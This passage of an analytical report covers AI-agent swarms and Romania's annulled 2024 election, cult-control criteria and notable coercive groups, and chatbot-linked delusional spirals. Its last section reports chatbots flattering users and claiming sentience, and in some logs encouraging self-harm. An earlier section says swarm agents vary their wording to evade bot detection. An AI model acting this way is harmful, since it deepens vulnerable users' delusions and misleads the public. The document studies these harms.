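Schroeder and colleagues, whose paper later appeared in *Science*, expect such operations to develop into what they call malicious AI swarms. A swarm is a group of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a common goal while varying their wording, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

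Older networks of automated accounts, or botnets, mostly repeat fixed messages on a schedule, so investigators catch them by looking for accounts that behave too much alike. But each account in a swarm could have its own slang, interests and sleeping hours. One might spend three months discussing school runs in a parents' group before mentioning that a local hospital is hiding deaths. Others could test twenty versions of the rumour elsewhere and pass on whichever got the best response.

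The evidence for AI swarms is mostly about their separate parts. Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory conversations, and groups of AI agents have developed their own shared norms. Schroeder and colleagues also point to the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites that copy articles across hundreds of domains, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. None of these is a working swarm. The operation that Anthropic found comes closer, with lasting personas and automated decisions, but it had little visible effect. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms to democracy depend on how platforms, media and politicians respond.

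Sceptics can use one of the paper's own examples. During Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this shows the limits of human labour, which AI can remove, but labour may not have been the main obstacle. If most people never saw the posts, or saw them only because they already agreed, then ten times as many posts might just reach the same small audience more often.

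The sceptics' case is stronger for national politics than for small communities. Forty agents would go unnoticed among millions of users but could dominate a neighbourhood group of 300, whose members already read one another's posts. The covert Reddit experiment showed that AI accounts posing as ordinary members can get people in such a community to listen to them. It is unknown whether thousands of small successes would add up to a national effect.

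### What Romania's intelligence files alleged

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. At the start of the month, polls had given him less than 1%. Four days after the vote, Romania's security council met to discuss possible interference, and on 4 December the president declassified the intelligence files from that meeting.

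The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) attributed Georgescu's rise to a coordinated TikTok campaign involving a network of 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Organisers used a Telegram channel to tell supporters which videos, hashtags and emojis to post, and how to alter a copied video so that TikTok would treat it as original. Bogdan Peșchir paid $381,000 in a month to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu, while Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing.

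The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* described a second method. Someone used an online marketplace to pay more than 100 influencers to describe an ideal president without naming anyone. Other accounts, some of them probably fake, then wrote Georgescu's name in the comments. Most of the influencers didn't know whom they were promoting. The ministry called the campaign identical to one Russia had run in Ukraine.

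Some evidence in the files also suggests there was no huge network of fake accounts. TikTok had identified 76 new accounts that existed only to promote Georgescu, and had linked other accounts using the same hashtag to real people who posted voluntarily. The ministry had found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day, and said the sudden surge in views came after the vote. Neither note mentions AI.

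### What the court decided

On 2 December the Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result after a recount. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, it unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative. Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff, according to International IDEA's *Romania* (2024).

The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) summarises the Romanian judges' reasons for annulling the election. They held that irregularities had distorted the free vote, the fairness of the campaign and the transparency of its funding. One candidate had gained from aggressive promotion through social media algorithms, without the labels required by law on election advertising. He had also declared zero spending, which contradicted the files.

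The judges also held that this candidate's "non-transparent and manipulatory use" of digital technologies and AI had put his rivals at a clear disadvantage. The summary doesn't identify any AI tool that he used. The judges may have meant TikTok's recommendation system, a form of AI that Georgescu didn't control. On the public evidence, Romania is therefore a poor example of AI persuading voters, but a more useful one of how a court judges hidden influence when it can't count the votes affected.

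Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared the case inadmissible. The treaty right he relied on covers only elections to a legislature, and the Romanian president has too little lawmaking power for the office to count as part of one. The decision therefore didn't settle whether the annulment was justified.

### Who paid

About two weeks after the annulment, the investigative outlet Snoop reported that Romania's tax authority had traced the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream pro-Western party. Euronews (2024) reported that the campaign involved 130 influencers and received 2.4 million views. Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu* reports that the party's contractor, Kensington Communication, denied promoting Georgescu and filed a criminal complaint. The company said someone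 had changed its hashtag on the marketplace from "balance and sincerity" to "balance and verticality", the hashtag the ministry had linked to Georgescu.

If the tax authority was right, a Romanian party had paid for the campaign that the ministry compared to a Russian one. Russia could still have hijacked it or helped Georgescu in other ways, but the resemblance between the campaigns is no longer good evidence of who was behind it. Peșchir denies wrongdoing and says nobody directed him, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek article reposted by ChainCatcher. Authorities have formally accused Georgescu's main backer of buying votes, but a 2025 investigation by VSquare found that nobody had proved the Russian influence suggested in the files.

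The question was still open in December 2026. In August, the High Court cleared the way for Georgescu and 21 others to be tried for alleged actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*, 2026). Prosecutors have also opened a criminal case into the annulment after receiving 600 complaints (Marin, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*, 2026). President Nicușor Dan's office is preparing a report on the annulment and Russian influence, but had not released it two years after the ruling (Digi24, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport*, 2026).

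### The rerun

Electoral officials barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. George Simion, another nationalist, won the first round with about 41% of the vote, then lost the runoff to Dan, who took about 54%. In the annulled round, Georgescu and Simion had together won about 37%.

Much of the demand for a nationalist candidate was evidently real, and it outlasted the campaign for Georgescu. This supports the view in IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* that his success came from a protest vote against the established parties. TikTok could still have determined which nationalist benefited. The rerun doesn't reliably show what happens without such campaigns, because anger at the annulment may have helped Simion, and Spotmedia's *Georgescu's promotion method on TikTok has been taken over* describes new candidates making heavy use of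 the same techniques.

### Did the court need proof of changed votes?

Georgescu won 2.1 million votes, about 350,000 more than the third-place candidate, so he would have missed the runoff only if he had lost roughly one in six of them. If each of the influencer campaign's 2.4 million views had come from a different voter, the campaign would have needed to win over about one viewer in seven to account for that margin. In the election experiments, even a whole conversation with a chatbot changed the stated vote of at most about 1 in 10 people. The influencer videos alone therefore probably didn't put Georgescu in the runoff, but the wider campaign might have.

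In the reasoning that the European Court summarises, the Constitutional Court judged the election mainly by its process. It found hidden funding, unlabelled advertising and unequal visibility serious enough to make the election invalid. It also asserted that these had distorted the vote, but did not estimate by how much.

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) gives the best guidance on when irregularities justify annulling an election. The Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, did not judge the Romanian ruling itself. In its view, a court must first establish clear facts that prove significant irregularities, then show that these may have affected the outcome. Requiring proof that they did would set "too high a hurdle", but the irregularities must at least raise genuine and objective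 doubts about the result.

Countries apply this differently. Estonia and Serbia appear to require only that an effect was possible, while Norway and Romania appear to require that it was more likely than not. Romania's election law has detailed rules for annulling an election at a candidate's request, but the Constitutional Court didn't mention them. It relied instead on its broad constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow proper procedure.

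The Commission also distinguishes what a campaign tells voters from how it operates. It doubts that a candidate's messages could justify annulment, since rivals routinely call each other's claims false. Success on social media is not an offence. But hidden funding and unlabelled advertising can break the law, and a judge can ask whether the breach was large enough to matter. Judges then don't have to decide which arguments voters should have believed. A network of AI accounts could therefore be grounds for annulment even if everything it posted was true, provided it broke the rules on funding or transparency.

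By these standards, the Romanian court was entitled to act without proof of changed votes, but its evidence and procedure look weak. The Commission wants candidates to have a chance to respond, and Georgescu complained that he had none. The Commission also warns against basing such a decision solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders cannot check it. Romania had declassified the notes, but they contained mostly allegations and summaries, with little evidence that others could test. OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis from a Polish research institute, called the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful.

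### Canada's threshold for a warning

A government can also respond to an influence operation before people vote. Since 2019, Canada has had a panel of five senior civil servants who can warn the public during a federal election campaign. The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections*, which replaced the original protocol after the 2025 election, provides for a sixth member from outside government. The panel decides by consensus and considers three things:

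- how far the incident undermines Canadians' ability to have a free and fair election;
- whether it could undermine the election's legitimacy and public trust in the result;
- how confident officials are in the intelligence.

Nathalie Drouin, a member of the panel, told Parliament that it checks whether a false story is circulating widely, whether the media or others have corrected it, and whether voters know about the correction before they vote (openparliament.ca). The panel doesn't have to estimate how many votes have changed. Under these checks, a widely shared lie that journalists have already exposed may need no announcement, even though the same press coverage would put it in Category Four on the Breakout Scale.

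The threshold is high because a warning can disrupt an election. One official said in 2019 that the panel couldn't intervene "like 20, 30 times", according to CFJC Today's *Federal announcement about a threat to coming election*. The panel issued no public warning in the 2019 or 2021 elections. In 2025 it again judged that no incident had a material impact, according to the Privy Council Office's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* (2025). This time, however, officials held weekly press briefings on threats. The panel can also have officials inform a candidate, contact a platform or raise the matter with a foreign government.

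A threshold this high could let a damaging campaign pass without an official announcement. But a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken annulment, because voters can weigh the warning against what else they know and still vote as they like.

### The campaign and the remedy

The Venice Commission adds that annulment must do less harm than letting the result stand. In Romania, the harm from annulment was certain and large. The court cancelled more than 9 million votes, the sitting president stayed in office beyond the normal end of his term, and the country waited five months for another first round. The campaign's harm was uncertain. It may have put a candidate into the runoff who would otherwise have missed it, but voters could still have rejected him two days after the annulment.

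The argument for annulment is that waiting might have made the damage much harder to undo. A president who won through a hidden campaign would have had five years in office, and removing him after he was sworn in would have caused a worse crisis. If a foreign state had run the campaign, Romania's independence would have been at stake too. These are good reasons for courts to have the power to annul an election, but they don't reduce the need to establish what happened.

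Annulling an election can also advance an influence operation's aims. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust, and that growing doubts about institutions could make people accept emergency measures such as postponed elections. Two years after the ruling, Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) found that each side still had its own account of events because there was no convincing explanation based on clear evidence.

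Before the vote, Romania had gentler options than annulment. On 20 November, four days before the vote, the electoral bureau ordered the removal of Georgescu's unlabelled campaign material. TikTok blocked some posts in Romania, but the Romanian Intelligence Service found campaign content still available on election day. Faster enforcement, or a public warning about the undeclared payments, would have let voters take the hidden promotion into account. A warning might have won Georgescu sympathy as a target of the establishment, but it would have left the decision with the voters.

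If Romanian law allowed it, a short postponement of the runoff would have given the court time to hear Georgescu, TikTok and the tax authority. The report about the National Liberal Party's money came out two weeks after the ruling.

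## Cults and the tests for coercive influence

The TikTok campaign for Georgescu reached a large part of Romania's electorate but was meant only to win their votes. A cult may have only a few hundred members, yet take their savings, their marriages and sometimes their lives. "Coercive group" is a more useful term than "cult", which people apply to almost any group they dislike. A coercive group controls its members' information, relationships and behaviour so tightly that leaving or dissenting becomes very hard.

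### Lifton's eight criteria

The best-known criteria come from research on "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme of forced re-education. Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, drew on interviews with 40 people who had been through it. Lifton, an American psychiatrist, identified eight features of such an environment. Suppose Maya joins a meditation community on a remote farm:

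| Criterion | Meaning | On the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members hear, read and say | There is no internet, and leaders open the post |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events that seem spontaneous and serve a higher purpose | A leader who has secretly read Maya's diary "senses" her worries |
| Demand for purity | The group divides everything into pure and impure, and nobody is ever pure enough | Maya feels guilty for missing her sister |
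| Cult of confession | Members must keep confessing, even to things they haven't done | Maya invents selfish thoughts for the nightly meeting |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is beyond question and supposedly scientific | The leader calls his teaching a proven science of the mind |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases cut off thought | Members dismiss every objection as "ego" |
| Doctrine over person | The doctrine overrides what members experience | Meditation makes Maya panic, and the others tell her this is progress |
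| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist | Members call people who leave "the dead" and never speak to them |

These signs are matters of degree, and Lifton set no threshold at which a group becomes dangerous. He warned against "facile comparisons", since many moderate groups show some of them. An army training camp restricts phone calls, has its own jargon and punishes dissent, but recruits know when the training will end and have a life to go back to. Lifton noted that some environments come close to total control while keeping alternatives open, and that these can even be good for people.

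Lifton applied the criteria to cults in a later preface to *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*. He described cults as groups with patterns of thought reform, manipulation from above, and a charismatic leader who increasingly becomes an object of worship.

### Hassan's BITE model

Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church who now helps people leave such groups, developed a more concrete checklist. Its name, BITE, stands for four kinds of control:

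- *Behaviour:* the group dictates where members live, what they eat, how much they sleep and whom they marry.
- *Information:* it lies to members, discourages outside news and has them spy on one another.
- *Thought:* it teaches members to see the world as "us versus them" and to suppress doubts.
- *Emotion:* it alternates praise with humiliation and makes members terrified of leaving.

Hassan considers a group more controlling the more of these practices it uses. Introvigne, in *The Truth Please About Steven Hassan*, objects that the indicators are broad enough to fit many religious, political and corporate groups. Introvigne has long opposed brainwashing theories, but his objection is fair and can be tested.

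*The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (Hassan, 2021) was the first attempt to validate the checklist statistically. Hassan wrote that nobody had done this for any of the older models, including Lifton's. In an online survey, 1,044 people answered 132 questions about how often a group had treated them in particular ways. The answers pointed to a single factor rather than four kinds of control. Hassan named this factor "authoritarian control", and it explained 35% of the variation. The four letters of BITE therefore help organise the checklist, but there is little evidence that they measure four separate things.

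The survey also can't show that the checklist distinguishes coercive groups from ordinary ones. Hassan recruited people through his own websites and forums for former members, and 83% of the respondents said they had left a high-control group. A proper test would give the same questions to people from ordinary churches, army units and sales teams, and check whether high scores predicted harm. About 70% of respondents had grown up in their group, so the results reveal little about how groups recruit adults.

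Newer research has some of the same limits. *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale* (2017) tested a different questionnaire on 138 people who described themselves as former members of abusive groups. It also found one common factor, and the respondents were more distressed than the general population. But people who volunteer for such a study may have had worse experiences than other former members.

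### Who joined the Unification Church, and who stayed

In the 1970s many parents believed that the Unification Church had brainwashed their adult children. The church's Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, claimed to be the Messiah and married hundreds or thousands of couples at a time, many of whom barely knew each other. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their children and hold them until they gave up their beliefs.

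The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the idea that the church's methods were irresistible. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that she followed more than 1,000 people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than 5% of attendees were still members by then.

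*Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), an American study with similar results, followed people through a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days, 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker ties to people outside the group than those who dropped out late, but they believed no more strongly in the church's teachings and felt no closer to the group. Measuring changes in belief would therefore not have distinguished joiners from late dropouts.

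These studies show that the workshops didn't turn ordinary people into helpless followers, but they don't show that the church had little influence. Persuading even 5% of people to reorganise their lives around a new religion is a large effect compared with that of late campaign contact in American general elections, which wins over roughly one voter in 800. The comparison favours the church, because people at a workshop had already agreed to listen.

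Barker's figures are also stronger evidence about recruitment than about what happens to committed members. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (Kent and Lindquist, 2020) discusses the work of the sociologist Janja Lalich, who says that brainwashing takes time and typically comes after people are first recruited. The high departure rate among people who joined is therefore better evidence about brainwashing than the 90% who never joined. But that rate is an average, compatible with very tight control over the few who stayed.

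Overestimating a group's power can do serious harm too. Barker found that parents were having children kidnapped who would probably have left on their own. Many of these children returned to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

### What the American Psychological Association rejected

In the 1980s the American Psychological Association (APA) asked a task force chaired by the psychologist Margaret Singer to report on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. According to *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* (Thomas, 1986), members of the responsible board mostly thought the final draft was good. But after four reviews, the board rejected the report in a memo (American Psychological Association, 1987) because it "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" that the APA required.

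One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that brainwashing was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing. The other, Jeffrey Fisher, complained that the report relied on anecdotes and flawed studies, and that there was no evidence that all of the supposed 3,000 cults in the United States had the effects it described. Neither reviewer defended the groups. Beit-Hallahmi expressed no sympathy for Moon and thought that psychologists should first deal with abuses in their own profession.

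The board also wrote that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. So the memo is good evidence that the case for brainwashing was weak in 1987, but the APA did not find that coercive persuasion doesn't exist. Opponents of the theory have gone further. ICSA's *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* disputes an article that cited the memo as proof that psychologists were almost unanimously on their side. (ICSA, the International Cultic Studies Association, mostly represents critics of cults.)

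Lawsuits gave both sides a reason to exaggerate. Former members were suing their old groups, and many American courts would hear expert evidence only if scientists generally accepted the theory behind it. According to ICSA's *Academic Disputes and Dialogue* (2005), this rule rewarded experts who could claim that the scientific community had rejected brainwashing. Scholars who testified also had to reduce complicated findings to yes-or-no answers. One of them, Larry Shinn, admitted that he had begun to believe the simplified versions he gave.

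### What both sides now accept

The two sides have moved closer together. Few serious scholars on either side think that cults turn people into robots. ICSA's *The Two Camps of Cultic Studies* points out that in 1981 critics were already describing conversion as an interaction between the group and the person. Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who defended the concept of brainwashing, insisted that the concept had nothing to do with destroying free will.

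Scholars who reject the word "brainwashing" still accept that social pressure can severely limit people's choices. Kent and Lindquist describe how Barker later interviewed a convicted terrorist groomed to be a suicide bomber. Barker concluded that social influences had arguably controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". Lalich describes a milder version, "bounded choice", in which members still decide and are responsible for what they do, but the group has restricted the options they can take seriously.

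There is also growing agreement that people join cults gradually. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory meeting, then an intensive seminar, then a residential stay, each a small step from the last. People with doubts tend to leave early, so those who remain increasingly agree with one another. Most evidence doesn't support the stereotype that everyone who joins was already mentally ill. Bereavement, family conflict or loneliness may be enough to make a warm welcome attractive.

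The two sides still disagree about whether "brainwashing" is a scientific term and how far to trust former members' accounts. Nobody knows how common coercive groups are. Tinelli and colleagues found no estimate for Europe, and the latest estimate for North America, 2.5 million people, is nearly 20 years old.

### Peoples Temple, 1978

Jim Jones founded Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in the 1950s as a racially integrated church that helped the poor. It later moved to California, where it had several thousand members. On 18 November 1978, 918 people died in Guyana, 909 of them at Jonestown, a jungle settlement of about 1,000 members. Roughly 300 of the dead were children.

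People first came to Jim Jones's Peoples Temple for the preaching, the politics or practical help. Committed members gave the Temple a growing share of their income, then their homes, and moved into communal housing. Jones had them sign false confessions and held meetings where others criticised or beat them. After former members talked to the press in 1977, hundreds of people moved to Guyana within months. There, Jones's staff held their passports and censored their letters. Jones repeatedly declared emergencies, and during at least one he had residents drink what he said was poison.

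In November 1978 Congressman Leo Ryan visited Jonestown to investigate, and more than a dozen residents asked to leave with him. Temple gunmen killed Ryan and four others at a nearby airstrip. Jones then told residents that soldiers would come for them and that they should die first. Adults gave cyanide to the children before taking it themselves, while armed guards stood nearby. "Mass suicide" is a misleading name for these deaths because the children could not consent and nobody can tell how many adults felt able to refuse.

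### Aum Shinrikyo, 1995

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga class that Shoko Asahara started in Tokyo in 1984. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan, more than 1,000 of whom had given up ordinary life to live in its communes. On 20 March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. They killed 13 people and injured thousands, and another victim died in 2020. Courts held Asahara responsible for 27 deaths in all.

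Aum's followers typically moved from classes to expensive initiations, and some then cut off their families and handed over everything they owned. In 1988 a follower died during a harsh training exercise, and leaders hid the death. In early 1989 they killed a member who knew about it and wanted to leave. Later that year they murdered a lawyer who was acting against the group, along with his wife and baby son. After all of Aum's candidates lost in the 1990 parliamentary election, its leaders worked on biological and chemical weapons. A sarin attack in Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people.

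Asahara taught that killing someone could save them from bad karma, and Aum called this *poa*, a Buddhist term for guiding a soul to a better rebirth. In Lifton's terms, *poa* was loaded language that also let the leader decide who should live. Most followers knew nothing about the murders. Prosecutors charged about 190 people, roughly 2% of Aum's Japanese members, with crimes of any kind, and far fewer took part in the killings.

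| Before the deaths | Peoples Temple | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Members lived in a jungle settlement with censored post | The most committed lived in communes without their families, but most followers lived at home |
| Dependence | Members gave up homes, incomes and passports | Commune members gave up all their property |
| Single authority | Jones controlled work, relationships and punishment | Asahara could present murder as a spiritual duty |
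| Escalating commitment | Donations, communal living, emigration, then rehearsals for death | Classes, initiations, renunciation, a hidden death, then murder |
| Outside threat | Ryan's visit and the departures | An expected police raid |

Lifton's and Hassan's criteria both omit threats from outside the group, which makes such threats easy to overlook. The leaders of Peoples Temple and Aum Shinrikyo turned to mass killing when outsiders were about to break their control. A group can therefore suddenly become more dangerous without any change in how it treats its members. This doesn't mean that Ryan should have stayed away, or that the Japanese police should have, since Aum had already killed many people.

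### Why the deadliest groups are a poor guide

The two cases are famous because they ended in killing, and groups with the same features that harmed nobody rarely make the news. A group with these features is therefore not necessarily heading for disaster.

Suppose a country has 3,000 unusual religious groups, 600 of which isolate their members. Three groups end in killing, and all three are among the 600. Isolation would then be a warning sign, but 597 of the 600 isolated groups, or 99.5%, kill nobody. A government that raided all 600 would be wrong nearly every time, and it might also create the outside threat that a dangerous leader fears.

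The Unification Church had a leader with supreme religious authority, demanded long hours of work and arranged its members' marriages. In Barker's study, most people who joined the church nevertheless went home. Some monasteries combine isolation, obedience, confession and shared property without becoming violent. To find out which features predict killing, researchers would need to compare violent groups with similar groups that stayed peaceful. They would also need to assess those features before anyone knew the outcome, because an ordinary sermon can seem sinister after a massacre.

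These cases are therefore better evidence of how bad the worst outcome can be than of how likely it is. A group can also do severe harm without killing anyone, for instance by taking a family's savings or persuading someone to stop medical treatment.

### What French and English law require

In a survey of 700 psychologists cited by ICSA, more than half strongly supported a law against brainwashing. A court could hardly apply such a law if experts can't agree on what "brainwashing" means. Lawmakers in France and England avoided the word and defined what prosecutors must prove.

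| Offence | Who is protected | What the accused must have done | What harm is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2001: abuse of weakness | A minor, someone whose particular vulnerability is apparent or known to the accused, or someone in a state of psychological or physical subjection | Fraudulently abused that person's ignorance or weakness | It led them to an act or omission that seriously harmed them |
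| France, 2024: psychological or physical subjection | Anyone | Put or kept them in subjection through serious or repeated pressure, or techniques likely to impair their judgement | Their health seriously worsened, or they were led to a seriously harmful act or omission |
| England and Wales, 2015: controlling or coercive behaviour | A partner, former partner or relative | Repeatedly or continuously controlled or coerced them, and knew or ought to have known that the effect would be serious | They feared violence at least twice, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted daily life |

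Suppose the leader of Maya's farm keeps waking her at night, makes her confess every evening and forbids her to contact her sister. After a year she is severely depressed, but she hasn't given away money or refused medical care. Under France's 2001 law, prosecutors would have to identify something she did or failed to do that seriously harmed her. Under the 2024 law, her depression could be enough if they proved that the leader's pressure had put her in a state of subjection and that this state had caused the depression.

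The English offence probably wouldn't apply, because a cult leader and a follower are not "personally connected" in the legal sense. It could apply if they were lovers or relatives. The leader would also have a defence if he believed he was acting in the follower's best interests, as he might well, and a court found his behaviour reasonable. He couldn't use that defence if he had made the follower fear violence.

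None of these offences depends on the number of victims or on what the group believes. Unlike the AI Act's manipulation ban, the French offences apply only once the harm has happened. They also leave people some freedom to join demanding religions. A convert who gives up a career to live in a convent may horrify her parents, but her choice alone is not evidence of a crime.

### Few people and deep change

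On the seven criteria for severity, coercive groups are close to the opposite of mass campaigns:

| Criterion | Coercive group | Mass political campaign |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | Usually few | Often millions |
| Depth of change | Home, work, relationships and identity | A few points on a scale, or one vote |
| Duration | Years for some, though many leave sooner | Most of the effect usually fades within months |
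| Stakes | Savings, health or life, and sometimes other people's lives | Usually small for each person but possibly large for a country |
| Knowledge and refusal | Newcomers rarely know what the group will later demand, and refusing may cost them their family or home | The source may be hidden, but people can usually ignore the message |
| Reversibility | People can rebuild their lives, but nobody can undo a death | A correction or a later election may help |
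| Counterfactual effect | Uncertain, because lonely people may have joined another group | Easier to measure in experiments, and often small in elections |

Public attention is a poor guide to the number of people reached. Barker (2018) reports in *The Unification Church* that 97% of the Americans in one late-1970s survey had heard of Moon, but the church probably never had more than a few thousand members in the West. In Britain, where many people imagined it had tens of thousands, Barker counted fewer than 150.

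Coercive groups have stayed small partly because close control takes a lot of work. Members have to welcome newcomers, fill their evenings, listen to their confessions and report any doubts they express. A chatbot can give constant attention to millions of people at once. Some users have come to resemble members of coercive groups without joining one.

An average can hide severe harm to a small number of people. One chatbot might lower 1,000 people's trust in their families by 4 points each. Another might lower the trust of 50 people by 80 points, so that they stop speaking to their parents, and have no effect on the other 950. The average effect is the same in both cases, so to distinguish them a developer would also have to report how many people changed by a very large amount.

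## Chatbots, delusions and groups formed around them

Since early 2025, some people who spent weeks or months talking to a chatbot have come to believe that they awakened a conscious machine, made a breakthrough in physics or received a divine mission. Others have become so attached to a chatbot that they neglect the people around them. A delusion is a belief that contrary evidence doesn't change. The press often calls delusions involving chatbots "AI psychosis", but Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

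### How a conversation becomes a spiral

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. These people or their families had reported psychological harm, and the team kept only logs with signs of delusion. The study can therefore show how such conversations develop, but not how common they are.

The loop starts when a chatbot agrees with the user. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and endorse their ideas. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed great significance to users or their ideas. One user was told that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT stoked an Alabama woman's religious delusions before her suicide.

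Memory then carries the belief into the next conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT remember past chats, so a new chat could start from a theory developed in an earlier one. Some users carried context over by hand. One had the chatbot describe its own personality, then pasted the description into new chats so that "she" would return.

The claims escalate because the user and the chatbot each build on what the other has just said. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. All 19 users wrote as though the chatbot were sentient.

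The conversations also take up more of the person's life. When someone had just expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as others. This is only a correlation, since a user who is already absorbed may both declare love and keep typing. But long hours with a chatbot leave less time for friends who might object to an odd idea, and isolation can help turn such an idea into a clinical delusion. A member of a support group called the Human Line told Michigan Public (2026) that he "got dopamine from every prompt" when he thought he was talking to a digital god.

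Even a rational user can get caught in this loop. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 50% chance that her new theory of gravity is right. She shows it to five physicists, each twice as likely to praise a correct theory as a wrong one. If all five praise it independently, the odds that she is right rise from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of about 97%. If she gives five compliments from a chatbot the same weight, she will also be 97% sure. But a chatbot that praises every theory has given her no evidence, so she should still be at 50%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) formally models this problem. Preventing chatbots from making things up may not solve it, because a chatbot can also mislead Nadia by choosing which true facts to mention.

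One person who set out to study AI personas described being in such a state from April to late June 2025. They passed transcripts between several models, came to feel connected to the AI through "a back channel in physics", and published blog posts about an impossible theory. They felt invincible and barely ate or slept. Work was also cutting into their sleep, which makes it harder to tell how much the chatbots contributed.

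In the logs, the researchers also found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. They discouraged violence in response to only 17% of the 82 messages about violence towards others.

### How many people

OpenAI published the best-known estimates in October 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into people:

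| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. At the same rates, a chatbot with a billion weekly users would have 700,000 people in the first row and 1.5 million in each of the others.

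These estimates are of how many people show signs of a condition while using ChatGPT, not how many people ChatGPT has made ill. Suppose that 0.1% of adults would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week even if chatbots didn't exist. Among 800 million people, that would be 800,000, more than OpenAI detected. The estimate is therefore as compatible with ChatGPT causing none of the 560,000 cases as with it causing 100,000 of them.

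OpenAI also warns about false positives, which are a serious problem when a condition is rare. Suppose 160,000 users really have symptoms and OpenAI's system finds them all, but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. That adds about 400,000 people, so five in seven of those flagged would be false alarms. The system is also likely to miss people, because they may describe suicidal thoughts in euphemisms or never mention them to a chatbot.

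A weekly figure also isn't enough to work out the yearly one. The total for a year could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

Counts of suspected chatbot harm are far smaller. The Human Line had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, and reports linked at least 14 deaths to delusional spirals. A review of psychiatric case notes by Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These counts miss people who never sought help or whose doctors never asked about chatbots, but there is at least some reason to blame the chatbot in the cases they include.

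People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. A classic paper from 1919 describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them through invisible wires. A chatbot might similarly supply the theme of a delusion that would have developed anyway. But unlike the imaginary machine, a chatbot can reply to the patient and agree with them.

OpenAI could learn more about causes from its own updates. If some users received a more agreeable version of ChatGPT a few weeks before others, and signs of mania rose first in that group, this would be much better evidence of a causal link than any weekly percentage.

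### The spiral communities

Some people found others who were having similar experiences. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes Reddit users who announced in April 2025 that their chatbot had "awakened" and soon began to post on behalf of its persona, the character it played in conversation. Most had started with GPT-4o. By summer, many accounts that had once discussed other things posted almost only AI-written manifestos, poems and appeals for AI rights. Spirals were so common in these texts that Lopez called the characters "Spiral Personas" and their loose ideology "Spiralism".

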